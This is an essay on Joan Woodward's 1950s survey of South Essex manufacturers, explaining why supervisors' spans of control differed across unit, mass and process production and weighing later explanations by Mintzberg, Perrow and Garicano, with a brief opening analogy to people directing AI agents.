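# Production technology and the supervisor's span of control: Joan Woodward's studies and their bearing on AI agents

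## The South Essex survey and its three types of production

Span of control is the number of subordinates who report directly to one supervisor. It largely determines how tall or flat an organization is. A factory with 1,000 production workers needs 100 supervisors if each supervises ten workers, but only 20 if each supervises fifty. With fewer supervisors, it also needs fewer managers above them, so organizations with wider spans have fewer levels.

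In the 1950s the British industrial sociologist Joan Woodward (1916–1971) led a survey of manufacturing firms in South Essex, just east of London. She found that supervisors' span of control varied with the way a firm produced its goods. According to figures that Mintzberg takes from her work in *The Structuring of Organizations*, a supervisor had about 48 workers in mass production, 23 in firms that made single items or small batches, and 13 in firms that ran continuous processes. Woodward published her results in a pamphlet, *Management and Technology* (1958), and then in a book, *Industrial Organization: Theory and Practice* (1965). Her idea that structure depends on production technology became a foundation of contingency theory, according to the Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management's *Woodward, Joan (1916–1971)* (2016). Contingency theory is the view that the best structure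 for an organization depends on its circumstances, such as its technology or size.

People who direct AI agents (AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human input) now face a problem similar to the factory supervisor's. Woodward's result raises the possibility that the number of agents one person can direct depends on the kind of work the agents do.

### Supervisors and their subordinates

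The first-line supervisor is the lowest level of manager and directly oversees the production workers. In a British factory of the 1950s, this was usually the foreman. Managers higher up direct other managers or specialists, which is so different from supervising production workers that a single figure for a firm's span of control means little. Among Woodward's firms, the median chief executive had six direct reports, while the median for first-line supervisors was in the high thirties.

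It can be unclear whom to count as a subordinate. Mintzberg asks whether to include a manager's assistant, or people whose work the manager reviews although they formally report to someone else. On a shop floor, the same question arises with a mechanic who spends his days on one foreman's machines but answers to the maintenance department. Woodward's figures are observed spans, the number of subordinates a supervisor actually had, rather than maximum spans, the number a supervisor could have handled before results suffered. A foreman with 48 workers is evidence that a firm ran that way. We can't infer from it whether he could have managed 60, or whether the shop would have done better if he had had 30.

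Management writers of the time taught that spans of control should be narrow because they assumed that a superior must direct each subordinate and also mediate many of the dealings between them. Lyndall Urwick held in 1956 that nobody could directly supervise more than "five or, at the most, six subordinates whose work interlocks".

### A research unit at a technical college

Woodward came to Essex in 1953 from the University of Liverpool, where she had studied dockworkers in the port of Manchester. During the war she had risen to senior labour manager at an ordnance works. In Essex she joined South East Essex Technical College, which Sewell and Phillips (2010), in *Introduction*, describe as an unfashionable place for research. A member of the Aston group, a Birmingham team that later disputed her conclusions, recalls in *The contribution of Joan Woodward* that the college then had even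 lower status than his own, which was not yet a university either.

The Human Relations Research Unit opened at the college in 1953 with Woodward as its director. Its stated purpose was to use social science to improve the performance of industry and commerce. Several agencies supported it, and some of the money came indirectly from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe's postwar recovery. Klein (2010) explains in *Working with Joan Woodward* that the Conditional Aid Scheme offered funds for industrial social research if the problem had some bearing on productivity and the work produced practical results.

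Woodward wanted to discover whether the principles in the growing body of management theory were associated with business success when firms put them into practice, an aim that *Organization Theory* (van Niekerk, 1979) quotes from the 1958 pamphlet. She did not set out to build a theory of organization.

The district suited a comparison of production methods. Ford's assembly plant at Dagenham dominated it economically and culturally, but Sewell and Phillips also describe many kinds of small and medium-sized workshops, typical of the Greater London economy before the war. Electronics, chemical and engineering firms were prominent among those that Woodward's team visited. The team could therefore find very different methods of production a few miles apart, in firms that drew on much the same labour market and were subject to the same laws. The choice of district also limits the study, because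 all of Woodward's evidence comes from one part of England in one decade.

### How the team surveyed the firms

Van Niekerk dates the fieldwork from 1953 to 1957, while Sewell and Phillips have the main study ending in 1958, the year the pamphlet was published. Van Niekerk reports that the team studied 91 per cent of the firms in the area with more than 100 employees, and Mintzberg writes that Woodward studied about half of all the manufacturing firms there. Both figures can be right if nearly as many firms fell below the threshold of 100 employees as above it, which is plausible in a district full of workshops.

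The survey covered nearly all the larger firms in South Essex, which is one of its strengths. With so few firms missing, it is hard to argue that its results reflect only the kind of firm that agrees to let sociologists in. The firms ranged from about a hundred employees to over a thousand, so Woodward had no findings on smaller workshops, where the owner may well be the only supervisor.

The team first meant to study the relations between line and staff, the managers who give orders down the chain of command and the specialists who advise them. They soon found that they could not study these relations in isolation, so they widened the inquiry to the whole structure of management and supervision.

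In each firm they then recorded several kinds of fact:

- the manufacturing processes and methods in use;
- the number of people under managers at different levels, from the chief executive down to the first-line supervisor;
- the make-up of the labour force, including the ratio of administrative staff to production workers;
- how far the firm laid down tasks and responsibilities formally;
- the firm's background and its commercial success, which they judged from such things as profitability, market share and reputation.

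According to the reference entry *Woodward, Joan*, Woodward also sought to explain differences in the number of management levels, the division of functions among specialists and the amount of written communication.

Visits lasted from half a day to a week. Half a day is enough to count the levels of management and the workers under a foreman, provided the firm has a clear idea of its own structure, but it leaves little time to learn how people on the shop floor get their work done or to notice that the organization chart is out of date. The team partly made up for this by studying selected firms from the survey intensively. This combination was unusual because research on organizations had until then mostly studied one factory at a time, and *Woodward, Joan* credits her work with showing what systematic comparison could add.

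### Textbook rules without textbook results

Besides rules about the span of control, Woodward tested management writers' recommendations for clearly defined duties, written communication, a strict separation of line from staff, and unity of command, under which each person takes orders from only one superior. About half of the firms had applied such principles to some extent. If the principles were sound, those firms should have been doing better than the rest.

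The team found that some firms followed the classical rules without prospering, while others ignored them and did well. The median chief executive had six immediate subordinates, which was Urwick's upper limit, but in five of the firms that Woodward classed as successful the chief executive had more than twelve. The firms varied a great deal in their pattern of organization, and the team could not relate the variation to size, industry or business success. Garrity (2026), in *Joan Woodward*, treats this challenge to the classical principles as central to Woodward's contribution.

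A null result like this has two possible explanations. The rules could have made no difference to any firm, or they could have helped some firms and hindered others, in which case the effects would tend to cancel out when all the firms were analyzed together. Only the second explanation gives a reason to keep looking for a way to group similar firms.

Woodward's team had recorded each firm's production methods, but considered technology as the explanation only after others had failed. Van Niekerk reports that technology, unlike the earlier candidates, was related to structure. This is a reasonable way to find a pattern, but it provides weaker evidence that the pattern holds generally, because with enough candidate explanations, one may fit a given set of firms by luck. The remedy is to test the same classification on firms outside the original survey.

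### From finer categories to three types

The classification rests on the idea that a firm's objectives, meaning the kind of product it makes and the markets it aims at, limit the techniques it can use. Woodward's example was a firm that sets out to build a novel prototype of electronic equipment. Such a firm cannot use mass-production methods, however well managed it is, because it has no long run of identical items to set the machines up for. On this view, managers choose a firm's technology only indirectly, when they choose its business.

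Woodward then sorted the firms by production system into fairly narrow categories. Van Niekerk, working from the 1958 pamphlet, counts ten. Mintzberg, working from the 1965 book, counts eleven and lists nine under the three broad headings that have since become standard. His list follows, with the number of firms of each type in two of Woodward's comparisons.

| Type | Finer categories, in Woodward's order | Firms in the comparison of management committees | Firms in the chart of first-line spans |
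|---|---|---|---|
| Unit production | Units to customers' requirements; prototypes; large equipment built in stages; small batches to customers' orders | 24 | 23 |
| Mass production | Large batches; large batches on assembly lines; mass production proper | 31 | 30 |
| Process production | Chemicals made intermittently in multi-process plant; liquids, gases and crystalline substances made in continuous flow | 25 | 25 |

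Unit production means making single items or small batches, usually to a customer's order. Mass production means making large batches or long runs of standardized items. Process production means making liquids, gases or similar products in a continuous or near-continuous flow. The names can mislead slightly because batch production is split between the first two types, and someone has to decide what counts as a large batch. A machine shop that makes a small batch of valves for one customer belongs to unit production, while a shop with similar lathes that makes valves in large batches belongs to mass production.

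A firm that builds electronic prototypes is an example of unit production. Nothing can happen until a customer places an order, so the work runs from marketing to development and only then to production. Salespeople need technical knowledge because every order is a new specification. They have to work closely with the designers, who have to work closely with the shop. The shop typically has simple machines that workers can adapt to many uses. Mintzberg quotes the organization theorists William Starbuck and John Dutton, who explain that an elaborate set-up does not repay its cost when lots are small, and that a customer's next order may make a specialized machine useless. Much of the adaptability has to come from skilled operators, who must understand what each new product requires.

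A car assembly plant like the one at Dagenham is the obvious local example of mass production. The firm first develops a model, then manufactures it in quantity and sells it from stock. Development ends long before production begins, and the stock of finished goods means that the factory does not have to respond to each sale, so the departments can work almost separately. In two of Woodward's mass-production firms, the middle managers in sales did not know the names of their counterparts in production and research, although they all ate regularly in the same canteen.

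An oil refinery is the standard case of process production. The product flows through the plant while operators watch instruments and intervene when a reading drifts. Mintzberg describes a giant refinery that needs only six operators, all of them in effect monitors. Such plants are very expensive and hard to put to another use. Woodward cites a butane plant whose owners expected to take twenty years to recover their investment. A firm investing on that scale has to develop the product and process first, then secure a market before production starts, because production is continuous and unsold output would soon fill the storage tanks.

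### Technical complexity

Woodward ordered the categories from unit production at one end to process production at the other, and called this a scale of technical complexity. She used the term in a narrower sense than the ordinary one, to mean "the extent to which the production process is controllable and its results predictable". A chemical plant ranks high on the scale because its managers know what limits its output. They can set a weekly target and expect to meet it, with more confidence than the managers of even the most modern mass-production engineering shop. Managers in unit production are least able to predict their results, since they may be making a product for the first time.

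The scale therefore ranks jobs by how predictable they are, not by how hard they are. Building a prototype radar set may take more ingenuity than anything done on a normal day in a refinery, but it ranks at the bottom because no one can confidently predict how long it will take or whether the first version will work. For this reason, several later writers objected to the word "complexity" and proposed other descriptions of what the scale measures.

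Woodward noted that the order is roughly the one in which the methods appeared in history, from craft work through the factory of the machine age to continuous-flow plant. She also noted that regulation increases along the scale, as the equipment takes over more control of the work. A craftsman sets his own pace and decides his own procedure, while the operator of highly mechanized plant does very little of either. Some unit-production firms in South Essex had many employees and some process-production firms had few, so a firm's place on the scale was not simply a proxy for its size.

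### Firms with more than one system

Some factories combine production methods. One might make a powder in continuous flow, which is process production, and then press and pack it on a line, which is mass production. Another might make standard parts in large batches and assemble them differently for each customer. Woodward's finer categories partly allowed for mixed cases, since she could list a firm's production systems under more than one category. Van Niekerk also mentions slight overlap between the broad types.

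A mixed firm belongs to two types and so cannot help to show how they differ. Woodward's comparisons therefore cover only the firms that she could assign to one type and for which she had the relevant figure, which is why sources give different totals for the same survey. The comparison of management committees covers 80 firms. The chart of first-line spans covers 78, with one fewer in unit production and one fewer in mass production. Both totals leave out some of the firms that took part.

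The difference of two firms hardly affects the averages, but the size of the groups matters more. Each type includes between 23 and 31 firms, and the 80 firms average only about nine for each of the table's nine categories. Samples this small can support the claim that mass production differs greatly from the other two types, but they are much less useful for finer questions, such as whether builders of prototypes differ from makers of small batches.

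## First-line spans in the three types of production

Woodward's chart of first-line spans has a separate panel for each type of production. Each firm appears once, in a band about ten workers wide, according to the average number of workers under each of its first-line supervisors. The average span is 23 workers in unit production (23 firms), 48 in mass production (30 firms) and 13 in process production (25 firms).

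The rest of the chart makes it unlikely that a few enormous assembly shops explain the gap by pulling up the mass-production average. As Mintzberg points out, almost no firm in unit or process production had a span even as wide as that average, so an ordinary mass-production firm would have been an extreme case in either of the other groups. The difference between unit and process production is less certain, because it is only ten workers, about the width of a single band, and each group has only about two dozen firms.

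Collins and Hull (1986), in *Technology and Span of Control*, say this rise and fall has been widely replicated, but van Niekerk reports that William Zwerman found no link between production type and first-line span in 55 firms around Minneapolis.

### The spread within each type

Some mass-production firms had spans in the nineties, nearly twice the average for their type, so others must have been well below it. This variation limits how accurately one can predict a particular firm's span from its type of production.

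Spans can also differ widely among organizations that do the same job. Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, examined 678 school districts in Texas, partly because they thought Woodward's sample was too varied to show much about any one kind of organization. The districts averaged 13.8 teachers per administrator, but ranged from 3.0 to 30.5. Schools are very different from factories, but a tenfold range among organizations with a common purpose makes the spread among Woodward's mass producers less surprising.

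### Means and medians

Woodward's figures are also cited as 23, 48 and 15, and often described as medians. Mintzberg's reprint of the chart labels the central figure "average number", and he writes of averages too. Only a different chart, for the survey as a whole, marks medians. The safest reading is that 23, 48 and 13 are means of the firms' own averages. For process production, Mintzberg gives "about thirteen" in one chapter and less than fifteen in another, which fits 13 but not quite 15.

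A few very wide spans can raise the mean well above the median. Suppose five firms have spans of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 90. Their mean is 48, but the median is 40, and four of the five firms are below the mean. Since some of Woodward's mass producers had spans in the nineties, the typical firm among them may have had rather fewer than 48 workers to a supervisor.

The two charts are also hard to reconcile. Weighting the three averages by the number of firms gives a mean of about 29 for all 78, well below the whole survey's median in the high thirties. A few very wide spans would normally put the mean above the median. For the 78 firms to have a median that high, at least 39 of them would need spans in the high thirties or above. Even if all 30 mass producers had spans that wide, nine firms from the other groups would need them too, which seems unlikely given those groups' averages of 23 and 13.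 The whole-survey chart may include the firms with mixed production systems, which Woodward left out of her comparison by type. Those firms would need fairly wide spans to account for the gap, so the team may also have calculated the figures differently.

Later accounts have rounded the numbers further. Meier and Bohte give mass production an average of 50 and a maximum of 90, and they describe a study of more than 200 firms, although the three averages come from only 78 firms.

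### Measures that rise or fall all the way along the scale

Most of the other features that Woodward compared changed in one direction from unit to mass to process production. The chief executive's span widened, from an average of four to seven to ten, and both the number of management levels and the proportion of managers grew. Van Niekerk adds that labour costs fell in the same order, while the proportion of graduates among production supervisors rose. Middle managers' spans narrowed. A narrow span at one level of a firm therefore did not imply a narrow span at the next. Supervisors in unit production had fairly small groups, but the middle managers above them had the widest spans of the three types.

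The proportion of skilled workers followed a bent path like the first-line span's, only upside down, with its lowest point in mass production.

The last two rows of the table show how the measures fit together by applying Woodward's averages to three hypothetical factories with 480 production workers each.

| Measure | Unit production | Mass production | Process production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first-line span | 23 | 48 | 13 |
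| Average span of the chief executive | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Non-managers per manager | 23 | 16 | 8 |
| First-line supervisors for 480 production workers | 21 | 10 | 37 |
| Managers of all kinds for 480 non-managers | 21 | 30 | 60 |

With the often-quoted span of 15 instead of 13, the process factory would need 32 first-line supervisors, still more than three times as many as the mass-production factory.

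Mass production has the fewest first-line supervisors in this example, but it has more managers in total than unit production. Roughly two-thirds of its managers must work above or beside the first line. A firm with a wide span on the shop floor could therefore still have many managers.

The last two rows describe slightly different factories. Taken literally, they would give the unit-production firm 21 supervisors with nobody above them, but van Niekerk gives the median firm of that type three levels of authority. Part of the explanation is that non-managers include office staff, so a factory with 480 production workers has more than 480 non-managers and needs more managers than the table shows.

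Another of the published ratios appears to be inverted. In Mintzberg's version, clerical and administrative staff rise from one per production worker in unit production to nine in process production, which is hard to believe even of a chemical company. The numbers make sense as nine production workers to each administrator in unit production, four in mass production and one in process production. That reading would also preserve the upward trend in administrative staff that van Niekerk reports.

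Average spans also tend to understate how many supervisors a group of firms needs. If two factories with 480 workers each have spans of 24 and 72, their average span is 48, which implies ten supervisors apiece, or 20 in all. They actually need about 27, because narrowing the span from 48 to 24 adds ten supervisors at one factory, while widening it to 72 removes only about three at the other.

### A sentence that contradicts the chart

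The first-line supervisor's average span of control more than doubles between unit and mass production, then falls. Van Niekerk, who worked from Woodward's 1958 pamphlet, also reports that the span increased along the scale of technical complexity, peaked in mass production and then declined. Wikiquote's page on Woodward attributes to page 16 of the same pamphlet the statement that levels of authority increased with technical complexity, while "the span of control of the first-line supervisor decreased". The claim about span is wrong as a description of the whole scale.

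The sentence is true if we compare only the two ends of the scale, where the average drops from 23 to 13. It is also true as a crude trend, since a straight line fitted to the three averages falls by about five workers at each step. But that line is far below the actual figure for mass production, which is the most striking in the chart. Someone who tests Woodward's result by looking for a steady increase or decrease could therefore find a weak relationship where there is a strong one. "Decreased" would be accurate without qualification for middle managers, but the sentence is not about them.

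### Whom the team counted, and when

British factories often had chargehands, senior workers who led a small group and might do production work themselves. Suppose a foreman oversees three chargehands, each responsible for 16 workers. The first-line span is 16 if the chargehands count as supervisors, but 51 if they count as workers, because the foreman is then the first-line supervisor of all 48 workers and the three chargehands. Classifying the chargehands differently thus moves the same shop from near the average for process production to just above the average for mass production.

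McLennan's *Electronics Limited* describes a company where researchers from the London School of Economics studied two departments with 370 male employees and 51 supervisors. Only 24 of the supervisors were at the first level, with spans of 15 to 17. Dividing the employees by all 51 would give a span of about seven. Confusion over levels would be most serious for Woodward's comparison if one type of firm tended to use chargehands and another did not, or if managers in different industries gave the same job different titles. Part of the difference between the types could then come from how the jobs were labelled. A half-day visit would not always be long enough to detect this.

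Some researchers avoid deciding who reports to whom by dividing the number of people at one level by the number at the level above. Meier and Bohte measured spans this way and obtained values as low as 0.2 for the central-office administrators who oversee a district's schools, which cannot be a count of one person's subordinates. Such a ratio is useful for comparing how many administrators a district employs at each level, but it can differ considerably from the number of people who report to one of them.

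Averaging within firms also hides differences between departments. A car factory's assembly line is mass production, but its toolroom makes single items to order, and the two may have very different spans. Woodward's averages give each firm equal weight, regardless of size. The figure of 48 for mass production is therefore an average across firms, which may differ from the average across supervisors because larger firms employed more of them.

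Woodward's team recorded each firm's span at one time, so the chart compares different firms and does not follow any firm through a change of production method. If a firm replaced an assembly line with a continuous-flow plant, its spans might narrow towards 13, but this is an inference from other firms that already had such plants. The firm might keep its old foremen and their territories for years.

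### Observed and maximum spans

Woodward's chart contains only observed spans, and these can be above or below the maximum that a supervisor could handle.

A supervisor who spent all 480 minutes of an eight-hour shift on his subordinates could give each of them about 21 minutes in unit production, 10 in mass production and 37 in process production. Whether ten minutes is enough depends on the work. If each worker needed only five, a foreman with 48 workers could take on another 48. If each needed fifteen, he could supervise only 32 properly, so his observed span would exceed his maximum by 16.

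A narrow span is just as ambiguous. If a refinery needs only six operators, their supervisor has a span of six even if he could manage twenty. The process-production average of 13 is therefore poor evidence that supervisors in such plants could not have handled more.

In other work, a narrow span may be close to the maximum a supervisor can manage. *On the Span of Control*, an article on the manufacturing website AllAboutLean, gives the example of the consultancy McKinsey, where first-level managers usually had only one to three people under them because the work needed so much coordination within the team and with the client.

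To find a maximum span, researchers need to know how results change as the span changes. *Managing span of control efficiency and effectiveness* is a case study of this relationship at the American carmakers Chrysler, Ford and General Motors. It measures results by how many vehicles came through right first time, how much hourly output the plants lost, and how often workers were injured. It also compares the periods before and after 2009 to see whether the wider spans after that year improved results.

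Unlike Woodward's chart, a comparison like this can provide evidence of a maximum. But 2009 is an awkward dividing line because General Motors and Chrysler both went through bankruptcy that year. A plant that loses experienced workers or cuts its maintenance budget may build worse cars regardless of its supervisors' spans.

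## Why spans widen in mass production and narrow in process production

A supervisor can oversee more workers if each needs less of his time. How much time they need depends largely on how many decisions are still to be made when the shift begins, and that number differs greatly among the three types of production.

### What the supervisor does all day

In mass production, specialists make most decisions about the work before it starts. Engineers lay out the line and choose the tools, work-study analysts divide the job into short steps and set a time for each, and schedulers decide what comes down the line and when. This is standardization, which means coordinating work by fixing methods, skills or outputs in advance. The foreman therefore doesn't have to teach his workers a craft or tell them what to do next.

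The foreman is still busy. Fifty-five foremen at an American car assembly plant of the period told interviewers about their jobs, and much of the work they described was coping with the unexpected. Machines broke down, parts ran short, and there were too few men for the shift. A foreman saw himself as the one who "kept the show going". The foremen who added their own pressure to that of the moving line were the least successful, although outsiders tended to imagine that foremen drove the men.

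Most of these foremen supervised 25 to 35 operators, well below Woodward's average of 48 for mass production, even though a car assembly line is about as standardized as manual work gets. Fixed methods remove routine questions, but a foreman's span may still depend on how often problems occur on the line.

In unit production, most of the routine questions still come up. A machinist with a drawing for a new part has to decide which machine to use, what to cut first and whether he can hold the specified tolerance. Having an analyst work this out for him is rarely worthwhile. If ten hours of study would save five minutes on each item, the firm would have to make 120 items to recover the time, and an order for three would save only 15 minutes.

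Skilled workers therefore settle many of these questions among themselves. Mintzberg calls this mutual adjustment, the coordination of work by informal communication among those who do it. They take the questions they cannot settle to the foreman, who has to know the work well enough to help. Woodward found that supervisors and managers in unit production were on average about ten years older than those elsewhere and had learned their trade more through long practice than through professional training. Such a foreman spends much of his day discussing particular jobs, which limits how many workers he can supervise.

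In process production, the plant's designers have built the rules into it. Pipes determine the sequence of operations, and automatic controls hold the temperature and flow. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, gave the typewriter as a simple example of a machine that replaces rules. Offices used to regulate the size and clarity of clerks' handwriting, and stopped once typewriters formed the letters. In a later paper with Reeves, Woodward redescribed her scale in similar terms. Managers control the work in person in unit production, specialists control it through impersonal systems in mass production, and machines control it in process production.

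This leaves small crews of skilled people to monitor and maintain the plant, and their supervisor has little reason to supervise them closely. According to Dawson's *Technology* (1992), Woodward argued that technical controls removed the need for close supervision and so improved relations between supervisors and workers. Robert Blauner, an American sociologist, reached a similar view in 1964 after comparing a print works, a textile mill, a car plant and a chemical plant. Dawson reports that Blauner found more discretion and satisfaction in craft and process work, and the most management control in mass production.

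Workers therefore had the most control over their own work in the types of production with the smallest groups. We would expect the opposite if supervisors had small groups so that they could watch workers closely.

### Mintzberg's account of unit size

Mintzberg explains Woodward's figures with two hypotheses. He expects units to be larger when an organization relies more on standardization, because a manager can supervise more people if they already know what to do. Greater reliance on mutual adjustment among people with complex, interdependent tasks should make units smaller. He prefers the term "unit size" to "span of control" because the manager's direct control is only one of the factors that determine a unit's size.

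The hypothesis about standardization covers skills and outputs as well as methods. Training can standardize skills, which is how Mintzberg explains the wide span in his own university faculty, where he and fifty colleagues worked under a single dean with no department heads. An organization can standardize outputs by setting targets and leaving the method open. The Bank of America had over 600 branches that reported directly to its headquarters. Its officers said they wanted branch managers to be self-reliant local businessmen. Mintzberg doubts that this was the whole explanation, since he thinks such a span would be impossible without tight performance targets, many rules and thorough training.

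He found some support in a 1974 study of department managers in retail stores by William Ouchi and John Dowling. They compared four measures of the managers' spans with two signs of how professional the salespeople were: the size of the store's training staff and its high-priced image. All the correlations were positive, and the measure of span they trusted most correlated significantly with both signs. But a high-priced image is an indirect measure of a salesperson's skill, and expensive stores differ from cheap ones in many other ways.

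Mutual adjustment could reduce unit size in two ways. When one person's work depends on another's, problems arise between them that a manager may have to sort out, so each subordinate takes more of his time. Mintzberg considers this the obvious explanation and adds a subtler one. People with complex, interdependent tasks have to talk face to face, which is easier in a small group. He cites research in which groups of more than ten tended to split into cliques and five to seven members was the best size for reaching consensus. Organizations appoint a manager for each group, however small, even if he does little more than speak for it. The measured span of control is then narrow, although the manager exercises hardly any control.

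A wide span can likewise go with very tight control. Mintzberg once spoke to eighty branch managers of large Canadian banks, and the discussion kept returning to their frustration with head office's rules. Even if their own bosses left them alone, the rules still restricted what they could do.

Training should widen spans, yet Marshall Meyer's study of 254 state and local finance departments found the narrowest spans in the departments with the most expertise. Meyer attributed this to the experts' need for frequent consultation rather than to their expertise. Workers in unit production are more like researchers on a joint project, who depend on one another's results and need a small unit, than like professors, who mostly teach their own students and can work in a large one.

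Woodward attributed the narrow spans at both ends of her scale to firms there dividing their workers into small, close-knit groups. The average spans fit this explanation only loosely. A foreman in unit production had 23 workers on average, more than twice the size at which face-to-face groups tend to split. He probably supervised several groups, and the best size for a group does not determine how many groups one foreman can supervise. The explanation works better for process production, where the average of 13 workers could be one large crew or two small ones.

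Coal mining is a further test, because the same machinery was used with two very different ways of organizing the work. Dawson describes a study of Durham mines by the Tavistock Institute, a British centre for social research. Miners had traditionally cut coal by hand in self-selected groups of six, with two men on each of three shifts. Their supervisor, called a deputy, provided services to the group more than he directed it. Then the mines introduced a mechanical conveyor along a long coal face, and management divided the tasks among separate workers. The deputies had to take much more control, which the miners resisted. Productivity and morale both fell, although the economic conditions of the 1930s also hurt morale.

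The remedy was to keep the conveyor but reorganize the work. A team of forty miners shared one pay system, and those who finished their task went on to the next one in the sequence. Management no longer had to provide all the coordination, output rose, and absenteeism fell. The case supports Mintzberg's view that one way of coordinating work can replace another. It also shows that technology alone does not determine how much supervision workers need, and that mutual adjustment can work in a group of forty if it contains smaller groups that depend on each other in an orderly way.

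### How often exceptions arise, and how hard they are

Standardization works only for cases that somebody has foreseen. Perrow therefore classified work by its exceptions in *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967). He used two dimensions: task variability, or how often cases arise that the usual procedure does not cover, and how easily people can analyze those cases. People can handle an easy exception by following a known method of diagnosis or looking up the answer, but they have to rely on experience, intuition or trial and error for a hard one. The two dimensions give four kinds of work, for which Perrow offered industrial examples.

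| | Exceptions are easy to analyze | Exceptions are hard to analyze |
|---|---|---|
| Few exceptions | Routine work, such as making screws and bolts | Craft work, such as making specialty glass |
| Many exceptions | Engineering work, such as building heavy machinery | Nonroutine work, such as aerospace |

Task variability determines how often workers need the supervisor's help, and the difficulty of the exceptions determines how long he spends on each one. If exceptions are easy to analyze, the firm can also write a troubleshooting guide or employ a specialist to handle them, so they may never reach the supervisor.

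Perrow's scheme separates jobs that Woodward grouped together. Building heavy machinery to a customer's order and prototyping new electronic equipment are both unit production, and both involve many exceptions. An engineer can calculate the load on a crane, but when a new circuit fails, there may be no one who knows why. If Perrow is right, the foreman of the prototype shop should have the narrower span.

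The scheme also applies better to tasks than to whole firms. In Dawson's example of an artificial-fibre factory, the production department runs a routine spinning process, while the development department experiments with yarn quality under great uncertainty. A single label for the firm would be wrong for one of the two departments.

Mass production is fairly clearly routine work, but process production is harder to classify. Perrow included steel mills that produce in bulk among his examples of routine work, while the organization theorist Raymond Hunt grouped process firms with unit producers as "problem-solving" organizations. Hunt argued that both deal only with exceptions. Every order is an exception for a unit producer, and the operators of a process plant are there to handle exceptions, which may be rare, because the plant does everything else. Mass producers have fewer and less critical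 exceptions than unit producers, and they handle many of them through formal routines.

### Garicano's formula

The economist Luis Garicano turned this kind of reasoning into a formula in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers meet problems as they produce, solve the ones they know how to, and pass the rest to a manager, who only answers questions.

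Suppose that each worker meets one problem per unit of time. Let *p* be the share of problems that workers cannot solve, and *h* the time that the manager needs to answer a question, measured in the same unit. If the manager has *n* workers, they send him *n* × *p* questions, which take up *n* × *p* × *h* of his time. He has only one unit of time available, so his span is at its limit when *n* × *p* × *h* = 1. Rearranging gives:

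span = 1 / (*h* × *p*)

As an invented example, suppose each job takes a worker an hour and each answer takes the manager 12 minutes, so *h* is 0.2. If workers cannot solve 10% of their problems, the span is 1 / (0.2 × 0.10) = 50. Those 50 workers send five questions an hour, which take the manager the full hour to answer. If workers cannot solve 25% of their problems, the span falls to 1 / (0.2 × 0.25) = 20, because 20 workers now send the same five questions an hour. These spans are close to Woodward's averages for mass and unit production only because of the invented numbers.

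The formula combines Perrow's dimensions. Frequent exceptions raise *p* unless workers can handle them alone, and hard exceptions raise *h*. Since the formula multiplies the two, halving either one doubles the span. The span is very sensitive to *p* when workers need little help. With 12-minute answers, reducing the share of unsolved problems from 25% to 20% adds only five workers to the span, but reducing it from 10% to 5% adds fifty. In highly standardized work, slightly better methods could therefore allow a much wider span, but a prediction would be useless if *p* were measured even slightly wrong.

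In Garicano's model the firm can influence *p*, because it decides how much its workers learn. Training costs money, but workers who know more ask fewer questions, so each manager can supervise more workers. If asking the manager becomes easier, the firm has less reason to train its workers and may let them refer more problems upward. This is one reason a skilled workforce does not always need a wide or a narrow span. A unit-production firm may need skilled machinists just to keep the number of questions low enough for a foreman to handle.

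Mutual adjustment, in which workers help one another, narrows the supervisor's span in Mintzberg's account but widens it in Garicano's. Suppose colleagues at the next bench can answer half of the questions a worker cannot answer himself. In the unit production example, the share of questions that reaches the foreman then falls from 25% to 12.5%, and his maximum span rises from 20 to 40.

Garicano's and Mintzberg's accounts can be reconciled if they describe different quantities. Garicano's formula gives the maximum span, at which workers take up all of the manager's time. Mintzberg explains the span an organization chooses, which may be smaller because people need to talk to one another. For example, a foreman in unit production might be able to handle 40 workers but have only 23. Woodward recorded only observed spans, so we can't tell from her figures whether foremen could have handled more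 workers than they had.

The formula also leaves out much of what foremen do. Garicano's manager never has to motivate anybody, cover for an absent worker or find missing parts. Foremen on the car assembly line spent much of their time on such emergencies, which were not always caused by a worker's lack of knowledge. One could count every emergency as a question, but then *p* would measure the reliability of the machines and suppliers as well as the workers' ability.

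### Why process production does not fit

Process production has the most predictable results of the three types. Its operators should therefore meet few exceptions, and by Garicano's formula their supervisors should have the widest spans. Suppose operators cannot solve 2% of their problems, each job takes an hour, and each answer again takes 12 minutes of a supervisor's time. The formula gives a span of 1 / (0.2 × 0.02) = 250, but Woodward found an average of 13, the narrowest of the three types.

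Mintzberg's hypothesis that standardization widens spans has the same difficulty. He describes the operation of an automated plant as totally standardized, but without the people. If standardization always widened spans, supervisors in these plants would have had more workers than assembly-line foremen had, but they had fewer.

The simplest explanation for the narrow spans in process production is that there were too few operators to fill wide ones, as in Mintzberg's refinery with its crew of six. According to Dawson, Blauner argued that continuous-process technology makes labour a fixed input. A car plant can add workers to the line to make more cars, but a refinery may need only the same crew to raise the flow through its pipes.

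Shift work divides this small workforce further. Many process plants have to run day and night, so each crew needs its own supervisor. Suppose a plant employs 52 operators in four equal crews. Each supervisor then has a span of 13, even if any one of them could manage all 52.

The electronics company in McLennan's case study shows that something similar can happen in mass production. Its 370 men worked three rotating shifts under 24 first-level supervisors. If the company spread them evenly, about 123 men and eight supervisors were at work at any one time. If all 370 men had worked the same hours under those eight, each supervisor would have had about 46 men instead of 15 to 17, close to Woodward's mass-production average of 48. But shifts cannot be the whole explanation even here, because at 48 men per supervisor, a shift of 123 would have needed only three supervisors. The company may have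 wanted one for each section of the factory, however few men worked there at night.

Steel provides better evidence that the number of operators matters. Mintzberg notes that steel companies use process production but need large operating workforces, and that their structures resemble those of mass producers. He concludes that Woodward's findings about process firms really apply to automated production, which is most common in process industries. If so, spans narrow when machines replace most of the operators, and a continuous flow of material alone does not narrow them.

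Crew sizes do not depend only on technology, however. The British sociologist Duncan Gallie compared two BP oil refineries in France with two in England, with a more and a less advanced plant in each country. Dawson reports that workers' grievances centred on shift work and manning levels, the number of people the company assigned to run the plant. If the two sides could argue about that number, the equipment did not fully determine it. Gallie concluded that technology mattered very little for industrial relations compared with each country's culture and institutions. He did not study spans, so his results do not contradict Woodward's figures, but they are a reason to doubt that refineries everywhere would have the same spans.

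We can learn more about the effects of technology from a single site, because its workers share a country and an employer. Dorothy Wedderburn and Rosemary Crompton studied one British chemical works and found, in Dawson's account, that supervisory relationships differed markedly with the production tasks and the systems that controlled them. Their finding is compatible with Gallie's comparison between countries, because technology may affect how a supervisor deals with his crew while leaving much about the plant for managers and unions to decide.

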